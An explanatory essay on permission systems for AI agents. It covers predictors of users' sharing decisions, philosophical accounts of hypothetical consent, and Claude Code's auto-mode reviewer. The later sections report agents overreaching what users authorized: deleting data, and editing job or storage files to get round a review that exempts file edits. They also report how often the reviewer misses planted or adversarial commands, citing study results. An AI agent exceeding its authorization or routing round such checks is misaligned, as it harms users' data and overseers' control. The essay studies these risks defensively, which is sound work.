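The friend who wrote about her illness never sees the permission prompt, so a better one wouldn't help her. The Council's position on the Digital Omnibus would let companies train AI on personal data without consent when they have a legitimate interest, though people would keep a right to object. The European Publishers Council points out that such data can concern people who have never knowingly used the AI service. The friend could object to a company's use of her email only if she found out about it, and after choosing "always allow," even the user may not know when the agent opened the email.

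## Predicting a user's permission decisions

An "always allow" grant applies one earlier answer to every later request that matches the grant's wording. A predictor uses the user's earlier answers to estimate how they would answer each new request. If the estimate seems reliable enough, the agent acts on it without prompting the user.

Suppose an agent booking a trip is about to send the user's passport number to a travel-booking tool. The predictor's inputs might include the type of data, the tool that would receive it, the task, the user's earlier answers, and the answers of people who have tended to agree with her. It outputs a decision to share or not, with a confidence score. If the score is above a set threshold, the decision takes effect. Otherwise, the user gets an ordinary prompt, and the predictor learns from her answer.

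A higher threshold means fewer mistakes but more prompts. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the predictor's coverage, the share of requests it decides without asking.

A predictor can correctly guess the user's answer and still allow a harmful action because, unlike an automated reviewer, it doesn't judge risk. The design is also fairly unusual. Of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, five predict what to allow from the context, such as the user's request or the agent's current state. They mention only one that learns from the user's past decisions.

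### Earlier predictors on phones and in Chrome

Phone researchers were the first to try predicting users' permission decisions. *Follow My Recommendations* (2016), by Liu, Andersen and colleagues, proposed a personalized assistant that recommended permission settings for a user's apps. In 2017, Wijesekera's group went further with a model that used a person's past decisions to infer their answer when the context of a request had changed.

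Google's Chrome browser uses predictions more cautiously when websites ask to send notifications. If the user seems likely to refuse, Chrome makes the request less conspicuous, but she can still open it and accept. A wrong prediction may make her miss a request she would have accepted, but it doesn't give a website any access.

Agents are harder to predict for because they handle many more kinds of data. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, point out that notable earlier work on voice assistants covered only 15 types of data, and that a conventional model needs retraining whenever a new type appears. Their own study covered 142. (This is a different group from the Wu and colleagues who surveyed 203 developers.)

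### Training an assistant on 205 people's answers

Wu and colleagues recruited 205 people in the United States and excluded two for invalid responses. The study used vignettes, which are short descriptions of imagined situations. On a custom website, participants trained a fictional personal assistant by choosing the tools and data it would need for various tasks and deciding what it could share.

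Each person answered 20 permission questions, and one question could involve several pieces of data. The questions came from a pool of 65 in eight areas of life, including travel, health and finance. In five of the 20, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need. For each piece of data, participants had four choices:

- Yes, always share.
- Yes, but ask me next time.
- No, but ask me next time.
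- No, never share.

When the data was necessary, participants chose "always share" 33.8% of the time on average and "never share" 10.7%. The other 55.5% of answers applied only to that occasion. They were most willing to give standing permission for entertainment (55.6%) and least willing for finance (22.2%).

Many participants either allowed everything or refused everything within an area. About 85% did so for entertainment and smart-home devices, but only 32% to 44% did for shopping, finance and travel. Among pairs of participants who had answered the same requests, 69.7% had similar preferences for at least 60% of the data types. Some of that similarity is expected by chance when most answers are yes, since two people who each approved 80% of requests at random would agree on 68% of them.

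### Combining one person's answers with other people's

The predictor combines two methods. The first, in-context learning, puts examples into a language model's prompt and has the model continue the pattern without retraining. Wu and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3-mini each user's age group, education, gender, and attitudes to AI and privacy, along with the user's earlier decisions and the task, tool and data type for each. The model predicted the user's answer to a new request and gave a confidence score. It could do this even for a type of data that nobody in the study had been asked about.

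Collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend products, predicts one person's choices from those of people with similar tastes. It starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each request. Most cells are empty because nobody has answered everything. The software learns a list of numbers for each user and each request, so that combining the two lists gives a high score where the user agreed to share and a low one where she refused. For user *u* and request *r*, the score is

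score(*u*, *r*) = *u*₁*r*₁ + *u*₂*r*₂ + … + *u*ₖ*r*ₖ

The same formula then fills in the empty cells. If two users have agreed on most requests, their lists will be similar, so one user's refusal to share her passport number lowers the other's predicted score for that request. Collaborative filtering can't score a request that isn't yet in the table.

Wu and colleagues combined the methods by adding the collaborative filter's most confident predictions to the language model's prompt as suggestions. Adding the less confident ones made the results worse. The language model almost always followed correct suggestions, but it tended to follow incorrect ones too.

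In tests on 7,563 decisions by 181 participants, the system predicted each fifth of the decisions from the other four fifths. Combining in-context learning with collaborative filtering improved accuracy only a little, to 85.1%, compared with 84.4% for in-context learning alone and 83.3% for collaborative filtering alone.

The test included only "always share" and "never share" answers. That makes sense if the goal is to learn standing preferences, but it leaves out all the cases where the participant wanted the assistant to ask again. Those cases made up more than half of the answers about necessary data, and the 85.1% doesn't show whether the model can recognize them.

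### Six mistakes in forty decisions

If a user's agent makes 40 requests a day and the predictor decides all of them at 85.1% accuracy, it gets about six wrong each day. A wrongful refusal may hold up the task until the user notices, but if the predictor shares something she would have kept private, she usually can't get it back.

When the model decided to share, its decision matched what the user wanted 92.8% of the time (precision); in the other cases it shared against the user's wishes. It allowed 85.2% of the requests the user wanted to allow (recall) and wrongly refused the rest.

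In the test data, 5,244 of the 7,563 answers (69.3%) were "always share". If the 40 requests have the same mix, the user wants to allow about 28 and refuse about 12. The model wrongly refuses about four of the 28 and wrongly shares about two of the 12. The table shows the same calculation for models with less information about the user and for a rule that shares everything.

| How the 40 requests are decided | Wrongful shares | Wrongful refusals | Accuracy |
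| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Share everything | 12.3 | 0 | 69.3% |
| Predictor, no past answers from this user | 3.8 | 9.5 | 66.9% |
| Predictor, her answers on 1 to 4 tasks | 3.1 | 5.8 | 77.7% |
| Predictor, her full history | 1.9 | 4.1 | 85.1% |

Without any history of the user's decisions, the predictor is 66.9% accurate, which is less accurate than sharing everything. The better argument for this version is that it makes less than a third as many wrongful shares, though Wu and colleagues present the 66.9% itself as encouraging. Adding the user's answers on one to four tasks raises accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, which is most of the improvement that comes from having a history.

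Wu and colleagues report 94.4% accuracy for high-confidence predictions, using a stricter threshold at which the model decides only 25.9% of requests and leaves the rest to the user. Of 40 requests a day, the model would decide about ten, getting one wrong roughly every two days, and the user would answer the other 30. Collaborative filtering alone did slightly better at its own strict threshold, with 95.8% accuracy on 27.3% of requests.

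Whether 94.4% is good enough depends on the cost of a mistake. Let *e* be the predictor's error rate, *L* the average loss from an error, and *k* the cost of asking the user. If she answers prompts correctly, an automatic decision is worthwhile only when

*e* × *L* < *k*

Suppose again that a prompt takes a user 10 seconds and her time is worth $60 an hour, so each prompt costs about 17 cents. If 5.6% of automatic decisions are wrong, they cost less than prompts as long as the average mistake costs less than about $3. A mistake about film preferences may cost less than that, but one about a passport number probably costs more. Prompts give less protection to a user who approves them unread, so for her a less accurate predictor could still do better than prompting.

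### Where the predictor fails

Prediction accuracy varied widely between participants. For 12.7% of them, every prediction was right. Accuracy averaged 69.7% for the fifth of participants with the least accurate predictions, and for one participant it was 49%, about chance. That person readily shared data about travel, health and smart-home devices but usually refused for finance, shopping and social life, so answers about one group of topics were misleading for predicting answers about the other.

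The predictor was also most accurate on data that people mostly don't mind sharing. It was right every time about fitness goals and hobbies, but only 59.1% of the time about payment details and 63.6% about employment details. Its errors on payment details were mostly refusals, and it refused 87.5% of the requests that participants would have allowed. Wrongly refusing is safer than wrongly sharing, but it can prevent an agent from making purchases the user wants.

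Wu and colleagues suggest setting different thresholds for different users and areas, and not predicting decisions about the data types on which people disagree most. Both changes would reduce mistakes, but users would have to answer more prompts about the data that is hardest to decide on.

### Predicting answers from a person's background

A new user has no history, so a predictor may have to rely on information about her background. Two studies from 2026 suggest that this information doesn't help much.

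*PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well nine language models could predict the answers 1,000 real people had given to privacy questions in five published studies, including Wu's. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 40.4% of the answers when given each person's experience with AI and attitudes to privacy. Across the models, this information raised the match rate by only 3.3 percentage points compared with no information about the person. Larger models and longer reasoning made almost no difference.

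The 40.4% isn't comparable with Wu's 66.9%, because the models that scored 40.4% chose from four or more options instead of two. Stated attitudes alone were often less useful for prediction than experience alone, which Flemings and Annavaram attribute to the privacy paradox, the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. People with a lot of AI experience, who are likely to be early users of agents, were the hardest to predict.

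Cui, Ding and Bi (2026), in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, trained a new kind of model on Wu's data. Their model, PATH, uses the fact that some permissions depend on others. An agent that may place an order, for example, must also be allowed to add items to the cart and use the credit card. PATH multiplies the probabilities:

P(order) = *q* × P(cart) × P(card)

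Here *q* is the probability that the user allows the order, given that she has allowed the other two actions. If P(cart) is 0.9, P(card) is 0.6 and *q* is 0.8, then P(order) is about 0.43. P(order) can never be higher than the probability of a permission it depends on, so PATH never predicts that a user would allow an order but not the card needed to pay for it. A simpler method that predicted each permission separately produced this kind of contradiction in 11.3% of its predictions. Multiplying treats the cart and the card as independent, so P(order) can be too low if people who allow one usually allow the other, but that error makes the prediction more cautious.

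PATH predicts only whether someone would choose "always share", and counts the other three answers as no. This avoids treating "yes, but ask me next time" as permission to stop asking. PATH had an AUC of 0.68 on 51 people whose answers it had not seen, which means it had a 68% chance of scoring a randomly chosen "always share" answer above a randomly chosen other answer. Guessing would give 0.5, and an older method did equally well. PATH had scored 0.90 on simulated data and 0.77 on users invented by ChatGPT, which suggests that artificial users are easier to predict than real ones.

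### Learning from answers nobody considered

All these tests count a prediction as correct if it matches the person's answer, but a match is useful only if that answer reflects what the person wanted.

Wu's participants had more help answering carefully than most users of agents do. The researchers asked them about privacy beforehand to get them thinking about it, and warned them with every permission question that the assistant might collect unnecessary data. Even so, only 3% of participants never shared data that the task didn't need, and nobody gave an appropriate answer every time.

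When the assistant wrongly presented data as necessary and participants believed it, they shared the data 78.2% of the time. When they recognized that the data was unnecessary, they still shared it about 38% of the time. Some may not have minded, since sharing more than a task requires isn't always a mistake. But participants shared about twice as often when they wrongly believed the data was necessary, so in many of those cases they would probably have refused if they had known it wasn't.

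A predictor in everyday use would learn from answers like these, and from many that the user gave without reading the request. Suppose a user reads a share *r* of her prompts and approves the rest automatically. Let *a* be the share of some kind of request that she would approve if she read it. Then

recorded approval rate = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*)

The developer in the earlier example read about a dozen of her sixty prompts, so *r* was about 0.2. If she would approve only 20% of some risky kind of command after reading it, her recorded approval rate for such commands would still be 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8, or 84%. A predictor trained on that record would approve the commands and would be 84% accurate when tested against the same record. More data of the same kind would only make it better at predicting what she clicks, not what she would decide after reading the prompt.

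A user who reads every prompt and approves 84% of them leaves the same record as one who approves 84% without reading, so Salerno and colleagues reject repeated approval alone as evidence of what a user wants.

The predictor also affects which answers it learns from. Cui and colleagues prove a limit on PATH's error that has two parts. The first shrinks, under suitable conditions, as the number of users grows. The second depends on how far the answers the system observes differ from those people would give to all requests, and it doesn't shrink with more data. The proof also assumes that every permission has some chance of being observed. A predictor that stops asking when it is confident would break that assumption, and might never detect that a user had changed her mind.

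People change their answers when an agent asks for data it doesn't need. In Wu's study, 68% of participants chose "never share" at least once when the assistant asked only for necessary data. This rose to 78.8% on the questions where it also asked for unnecessary data, even though there were only five of those questions.

### Two predictors that act on past approvals

Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, built a coding agent that learns how often to check in with its developer. It describes each proposed action with 13 numbers, such as the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions. It then combines them into a score between 0 and 1 by logistic regression, a standard method that gives each number a weight. After every answer, the program adjusts the weights. In the textbook version of this method, the adjustment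 is

new weights = old weights + *η* × (*y* − score) × inputs

where *η* sets the size of the step and *y* is 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial. An approval the developer considered for a minute and one she gave without looking both enter the formula as 1. According to Shukla and colleagues, five approvals on one file can lower the bar for changes to that file in later sessions.

Hedwig has three possible outcomes instead of two. In Shukla and colleagues' example, actions that score above 0.90 run silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 run but appear in a summary for the developer to inspect, and those below 0.20 trigger a prompt. The middle band reduces interruptions, but inspecting an action afterwards helps only if the developer can undo it, and Hedwig doesn't yet account for reversibility. Fixed rules override the score, so a ban on editing a folder holds however many edits the developer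 has approved elsewhere. The developer can also withdraw trust from one area of the code without resetting the rest.

The label problem is clearest in another of Hedwig's settings. Once a developer's approval rate reaches 90%, Hedwig infers that she prefers fewer check-ins and skips some questions about low-risk plans. According to Anthropic's published figures, Claude Code users approve at least 93% of permission prompts. If they did the same in Hedwig, the typical user would pass 90%, and approvals she gave without reading would count toward giving her agent more freedom.

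Shukla and colleagues have not tested Hedwig on real users. They trained it on 20 invented decisions by a cautious developer, repeated three times, and had it carry out two small programming tasks. A separate language model judged that four of the 11 proposed changes needed the developer's approval. Hedwig asked about all four, plus two others. With a permissive developer's history, it asked four times, although the judge model found no questions necessary. These results show that the agent responds to different histories, at least when every answer in the history is deliberate.

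Yan reports that the permission assistant in another system, Janus, generalizes from much less, turning a single decision into a broader rule, and that tests with simulated users showed a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. The developer's `python *` rule had the same problem, although she at least saw its wording before accepting it.

Better records could reduce the problem. Hedwig already records how carefully a developer reviews changes, and a predictor could give less weight to approvals that came too quickly for the user to have read the request. Speed is an imperfect sign, though, because a developer who has just told the agent to run a particular command can knowingly approve it in half a second.

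## Whether a predicted decision counts as consent

Suppose a permission predictor learns only from answers the user thought about, adjusts when she changes her mind, and is never wrong. Her agent is booking a trip and needs to send her passport number to a booking tool. The predictor correctly predicts that she would agree if she read the whole request, so the agent sends the number without asking her.

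If a user complains that an agent acted on a prediction of her decision without asking her, the company behind the agent can reply that she got what she would have chosen, and she can answer that she didn't choose it. The company is appealing to hypothetical consent, the consent a person would have given if asked or if circumstances had been different in some other way.

### An agreement that nobody made

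In his 1973 essay *The Original Position*, Dworkin denied that an imagined agreement has any force of its own, writing that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". He was criticizing the philosopher John Rawls, who defended two principles of justice partly by arguing that people would agree to them if they didn't know their own talents and tastes.

Dworkin gives the example of two poker players who discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is one card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he is about to win. The first player could say that the other would have agreed to this rule before the game. Dworkin thinks this only points out that the rule is fair. If it is, its fairness is the reason to follow it, and the imagined agreement adds nothing. Similarly, the airline's need for the passport number may be a good reason to send it, but the user's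 imagined "yes" isn't an additional reason.

The timing of a predicted decision also matters. Suppose Dworkin would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday but learned on Tuesday that it was valuable. Nobody may force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday. A predictor trained on old answers can make the same mistake, for example if the user has just learned that the travel company leaked its customers' data.

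Dworkin made an exception for a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding. If there is every reason to think the man would accept a transfusion, that helps to justify giving him one, even if he later has a religious conversion and condemns the doctor. His will was inclined towards the transfusion at the time, so he "lost nothing by not being consulted". Even if a predictor always got a user's inclination right, the user may still have lost something by not being consulted.

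### What asking is for

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, argues that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. He first answers the objection that only the reasons behind the consent matter. An unconscious patient might have accepted a transfusion because she feared death, loved life or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor doesn't need to know which, because what matters to the doctor is that she would have agreed.

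Enoch then asks why actual consent matters, and whether hypothetical consent can serve the same purpose. Hypothetical water, by comparison, can't replace actual water, because it doesn't quench thirst. He thinks consent protects two values, which he calls nonalienation and sovereignty.

Nonalienation means living by one's own deep commitments. Enoch compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if awake. One is a Christian Scientist with a religious objection, and the other is a man who is afraid of needles and may see his fear as something to overcome. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the man, but that treating the Christian Scientist is at least more troubling because it attacks something central to who she is. Hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation because what people would agree to can reveal such commitments.

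Sovereignty is having the final say. Enoch imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass him the salt at dinner. None of his deep commitments are at stake, but the decision is his, so she should pass it if he insists. What he would have decided under other conditions doesn't matter. When sovereignty is at stake, Enoch agrees with Dworkin that hypothetical consent doesn't count as consent.

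This defence gives permission predictors only limited support, because few tool calls involve anyone's deep commitments. The passport number is more like the salt. If the user minds, it is probably because she wanted to decide for herself. But if an agent is about to reveal someone's religion or illness, a prediction that that person would refuse is a strong reason for it to stop.

Some small actions, such as listing a folder, don't need actual consent. Enoch mentions Dougherty's example of someone who gently touches a sleeping train passenger to wake them at the last stop. Enoch also allows that hypothetical consent can make an act less wrong without making it permissible. On that view, the company wronged the user less than it would have wronged someone who would have refused. He attributes to Stark's *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (2000) the narrower view that a person's hypothetical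 consent affects her own reasons for action but not how others may treat her.

Even a perfect prediction of what someone would say if asked may also fail to justify acting without asking. Enoch borrows an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil about an absent colleague who would gladly lend his book if asked, but would resent anyone who borrowed it without asking. Correctly predicting his "yes" would not make it right to take the book. Past answers to permission prompts can't show whether a user would resent not being asked, because the user was asked each time.

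### Evidence, delegated power and reversible defaults

A prediction can be evidence of what the user has already agreed to. If she told the agent to book an international flight, a reliable prediction that she would share her passport number supports reading her instruction as permission to share it. On Dougherty's account, such evidence helps determine the scope of consent. The consent itself comes from her instruction, so a prediction cannot replace a relevant instruction she never gave.

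Software can also use predictions to exercise a power the user has delegated. By turning the predictor on, she may have let it decide for her, much as a homeowner lets a builder choose the tiles. Her permission then comes from that earlier choice and may cover some decisions she would have made differently.

Software can use a prediction to set a reversible default. It fills in the likely answer, tells the user, and gives her time to change it before anything important happens. Chrome's less conspicuous notification requests work in a similar way. The default doesn't need to count as consent if the user can still decide. This works well for a draft email but not for a passport number, which she can't take back once the agent has sent it.

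A company that defends an automatic "yes" by citing the predictor's accuracy is treating the prediction as evidence that the user consented. It still has to identify what she did to consent, or show that she delegated the decision.

### Patients who cannot answer

Medicine has debated acting on predicted choices for much longer. When an adult patient can no longer make decisions, a surrogate, usually a relative, often decides for her. In many countries the surrogate has to choose as the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a moral claim that others should act on what the patient would have decided and a question about what she would have decided, which is the only part a predictor can help with.

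Relatives aren't very good at predicting what a patient would choose. The same article cites a systematic review in which surrogates were wrong in about a third of cases. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) write in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* that surrogates do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best.

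In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a statistical alternative, the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education and other characteristics, and about what treatment they would want in various situations. A model would then use the links between characteristics and treatment preferences to estimate what a particular patient would want.

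Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, proposed a personalized version, a language model trained further on the patient's own emails, medical records, questionnaire answers and other material. They describe S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A model trained on her own writing might predict that she would, even if a survey-based predictor showed that most similar young women would not.

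There is still little evidence that predicting people's decisions works. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that another team's prototype, which used somewhat different methods, was up to 70.6% accurate, roughly matching or exceeding typical estimates for human surrogates. It also cites a study that used interviews to simulate 1,052 people. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

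The 85% is relative to how often people repeated their own answers. If they repeated 80% of them, to take an invented figure, the simulations would have matched about 68%. This inconsistency is also a problem for the idea of a perfect predictor, because if a user might say yes on Monday and no on Thursday when nothing relevant has changed, there may be no single answer to predict.

### Objections to predicting a patient's choice

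Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, compares these predictors to a problem in law. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 people at a concert climbed the fence without paying. Many people think a court shouldn't make a spectator pay damages merely because there is a 90% chance that he was one of them. Sharadin concludes that anyone who considers this a serious problem in court should also worry about it in hospital, while someone who thinks the legal worry is a mistake can dismiss both.

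John (2018), in *Messy autonomy*, shares the unease about relying on predictors for life-or-death decisions. Earp and colleagues attribute to him a strong version of the objection: a decision for a formerly autonomous patient should use only the reasons, values and evidence that she would have considered herself. For example, a woman deciding about tube feeding might give no weight to what other women her age prefer, in which case a decision made for her should not rely on their preferences either.

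Using the patient's own words helps answer both objections, though perhaps not fully. Critics of the personalized version point out that the language model could reproduce views common in its original training data instead of the patient's. Earp and colleagues consider this a technical problem that developers can address.

They also accuse their critics of a double standard. A relative who remembers a recent conversation may know what the patient wanted without knowing why, and few people would say that acting on that knowledge disrespects the patient. This is a good reply to the demand for reasons but a weaker one to the worry about statistics, because the relative is reporting something the patient said.

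Another critic, Mainz, objects that people can have preferences about how others predict their choices. A patient might not want doctors to infer her wishes from her social media posts, even if they would infer them correctly. Earp and colleagues answer that people should be able to choose in advance whether to have a predictor and what information it may use. This is sensible, but it makes the patient's earlier choice matter as well as the accuracy of the prediction.

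### The user can be asked

A doctor treating an unconscious patient has to act without the patient's decision, so sovereignty loses much of its relevance, as Enoch recognizes. But an agent's user can usually answer a prompt in a few seconds, so the company behind the agent is choosing to use a predicted decision when it could get a real one. Even when the user is asleep, many tasks can wait until morning.

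The difference between predicting a user's decision and asking her is smaller when prompts are frequent, because she may then click without reading. A good prediction could match her wishes better than that click does. The prediction still wouldn't be her decision, but an unread click might not be one either.

An agent's predictions are also easier to check, because the agent can ask its user. Earp and colleagues (2026) note that nobody can confirm a prediction with a patient who dies, and that a patient who recovers may no longer want what she wanted before. An agent could ask its user about a random sample of predicted decisions before acting on them, then compare her answers with the predictions. This would test the predictor properly only if she read the prompts.

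Medicine is a poor guide when a person's likely choice conflicts with her deeper values. Earp and colleagues now say their predictor should follow the deeper values. They wouldn't want doctors to withhold intravenous medicine just because the patient would have refused it out of a morbid fear of needles.

The same approach could let an AI agent override a user's actual "no" because it had inferred that she really wanted the action. Enoch describes a composer who insists that an apparent mistake in her score is intentional. Other people might correct it out of loyalty to her deeper aims, but they couldn't claim to be respecting her sovereignty. Similarly, a company that overrides a user's refusal can't call the result her decision.

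### Software that consents for a person

As early as 2009, Le Métayer and Monteleone proposed privacy agents, programs that would manage consent to the use of personal data on someone's behalf. A program that follows requirements the person has set is applying her decision, but one that predicts decisions she hasn't made needs a different justification.

IEEE Computer Society's *AI and the Ethics of Automating Consent* (2018), which introduces a paper of the same name by Jones, Kaufman and Edenberg, quotes their view that consent changes the relations between two parties "about a clearly defined action", such as surgery or borrowing a car. Turning on a predictor doesn't define any particular action, so if it counts as consent, the user is consenting to a way of making decisions.

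Jones, Kaufman and Edenberg consider software that makes and communicates consent decisions for a person. They accept that it may improve on take-it-or-leave-it notices, but argue that the goal should be a partnership, with responsive design and continual consent. For a permission predictor, continual consent could mean that the user regularly sees its decisions and chooses whether to keep using it, which would take some of the attention the predictor was supposed to save.

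The GDPR requires consent to be a deliberate act by the user, and a prediction of her decision isn't one. Turning on the predictor could count as consent, but only for purposes specific enough for her to understand when she turns it on.

Medical law generally keeps a person in charge. Where relatives have legal authority to decide for a patient, Earp and colleagues would let them choose how to use the predictor. Nobody has that role when a permission predictor acts whenever its confidence is high enough.

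### What a user must know to delegate

If the user gave no relevant instruction and the action can't be undone, the best argument that a predicted decision has her permission is that she delegated the decision to the predictor. This requires at least one real decision from her, to turn the predictor on. A company might instead turn it on for everyone because its data show that most people would choose it, but then the company has only predicted that she would delegate. Clicking "decide for me" without reading it at the end of a tiring afternoon is hardly better evidence of consent.

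The user also has to know whether she is telling the agent to answer as she would or to decide for her. If the agent shares something she would have kept private, it has broken the first instruction but may have followed the second. A company that advertises a tool that learns her preferences is offering the first, and it shouldn't claim after a mistake that she agreed to the second.

A user needs to know more about a predictor's errors than a single accuracy figure. If a predictor is 99% accurate, makes 200 decisions in a working week (40 a day), and its errors are independent, the chance of a week without a mistake is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A user who understands this can accept a mistake in most weeks in exchange for fewer prompts, but one who has seen only "99% accurate" may expect almost none. She also needs to know which kinds of information the predictor handles worst. Wu and colleagues'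 predictor, for example, did much worse on payment details than on hobbies.

Information about errors can change whom people trust to decide. Earp and colleagues cite research in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. Users might react the same way to a predictor's error rates, though nobody in these studies was choosing how much to trust an AI agent.

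The user should also know whether the predictor uses other people's answers. One test that Earp and colleagues discuss is whether she would see the information as suitably related to her own preferences, or at least not reject it. She might accept strangers' answers as a guide to her taste in films but not to what she would reveal about her health.

Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, adds that there may be several reasonable ways to choose and weigh a predictor's inputs. Two reasonable predictors could then disagree about the same passport number, so a user needs to know roughly how her predictor works. Letting people exclude other users' answers might make predictions only slightly worse, since those answers improved Wu and colleagues' predictor by less than a percentage point.

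To correct the predictor, the user has to see what it decided. A log of tool calls won't help much if it doesn't show which calls relied on a prediction, or if it records only that a tool received "profile data". She should be able to stop predictions for one kind of information, such as health, without losing them for everything else. Before she delegates, she also needs to know which actions she can't reverse, since turning the predictor off won't undo them.

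She has a lot to learn, but most of it only once. Learning it might take no longer than reading one afternoon's prompts.

### Why accuracy isn't enough

A predictor can be right about every decision a user would make without having her permission to decide. Suppose two users' predictors are both right about every request for a year, and their agents share the same information with the same tools. Only the first user gave her predictor permission, because she turned it on after learning how it worked, while the company enabled the second user's without telling her.

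Consent doesn't always require the agent to predict the user's choice accurately. If a user tells her agent to book a table at a random nearby restaurant, she has consented to the booking even if she would never have picked that restaurant herself.

A more accurate predictor causes fewer unwanted actions and is more sensible to delegate to. It can also provide better evidence of what an instruction was meant to cover. But if a company hides the predictor and never offers the user a choice about it, making it more accurate doesn't give the user that choice.

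## Automated reviewers that replace the prompt

An automated reviewer is a model that decides whether an agent's action may run. It checks whether the action is dangerous and whether it goes beyond what the user asked for, without needing to know her habits. It can therefore stop a command that she would have approved without reading. An accurate permission predictor would let that command through, because it estimates how a particular user would answer the prompt.

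### What happens to an action in auto mode

In Claude Code's auto mode, many actions never reach the reviewer. The program first applies the user's stored rules, except very broad ones such as `python *`, which auto mode suspends. It then lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without review. Anthropic exempts these edits because reviewing each one would slow routine coding, and because developers can inspect them through version control, which keeps earlier copies of the files.

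Most other actions go to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. The reviewer gets the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't argue for its action. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, which could contain an attacker's instructions.

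The reviewer did worse on overreach when Anthropic also gave it the explanations and results. With the tool calls alone, it missed the least but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Without the results, the reviewer also can't tell whether an agent trying to cancel a job called "abc123" found that name in a list or made it up.

The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 ordinary tool calls, the first stage flagged 8.5% and the second reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also released some actions that the first had rightly stopped, which raised the share of real overreach that got through from 6.6% to 17%, about five more of the 52 cases.

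At launch, the reviewer had more than twenty rules about what to block, covering destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing other people's review. The reviewer also has to decide what the user authorized. Under its instructions, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an order.

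A user can lift some blocks by telling the agent specifically what it may do. Anthropic gives the example of a force push, which overwrites the history of a shared repository. Saying "You can force-push" doesn't lift the block, because the user must also name the branch. Her approval normally covers only one action. This requires much more specific consent than clicking "always allow".

The user can't lift every block this way. Anthropic says it designed the reviewer never to approve data exfiltration, such as sending the user's code or passwords to an outside service. To do that, she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

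When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

Auto mode would probably have saved the developer's folder of recordings. It would have suspended her `python *` rule and sent the script to the reviewer, which by default blocks actions that irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session. The reviewer might still have taken "finish the job" as permission. Auto mode would have been less likely to stop the command that renamed her 200 recordings, because it generally allows local file operations in the project folder, and nothing in the command showed that the old names were the only record of the dates.

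### How often the reviewer is wrong

The 17% miss rate, published soon after auto mode's launch in March 2026, is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined happened because the reviewer inferred more permission from something the user had said than the user had given. Anthropic reported that every fix it had tried had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

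In August, Anthropic reported that the reviewer had missed 11% of the planted commands in its experiment with 1,053 testers. It also reported that after it strengthened the reviewer, the miss rate in an outside company's adversarial tests fell from 12% to 7%. Each test used different actions, so these figures don't show a steady improvement.

The reviewer did much worse in an independent test of ambiguous requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how vague they were, how many targets they could match and how much damage a mistake could do. For each request, fixed rules determined which targets the agent was allowed to touch.

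The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. An action counted as unsafe if it affected a target outside the permitted set.

| | Unsafe actions let through | Safe actions blocked |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Reviewed actions | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits, exempt from review | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

The exempt edits mattered because the agent often couldn't find the usual command for a task and instead edited the file where the test environment recorded its jobs or stored objects. The edit had the same effect as the command. Version control is little protection when a file controls something live, because the damage may be done before anyone restores the earlier copy.

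Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81.0% miss rate with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together, while Anthropic used cases of overreach from real work. One kind of task, deleting stored files, produced 78 of the 115 misses. Without it, the miss rate is still 64% (37 of 58). Another model judged whether each action was safe, though a person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44.

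The test covered one agent model and the April 2026 version of auto mode. Anthropic has since changed the reviewer's default model and given it more information, such as whether a repository has unsaved work. The results are still a reason for caution about vague requests, because the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode on, compared with 29.7% with no permission checks.

### Harm in flagged sessions

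Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions from May and June 2026 is more favourable to auto mode. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

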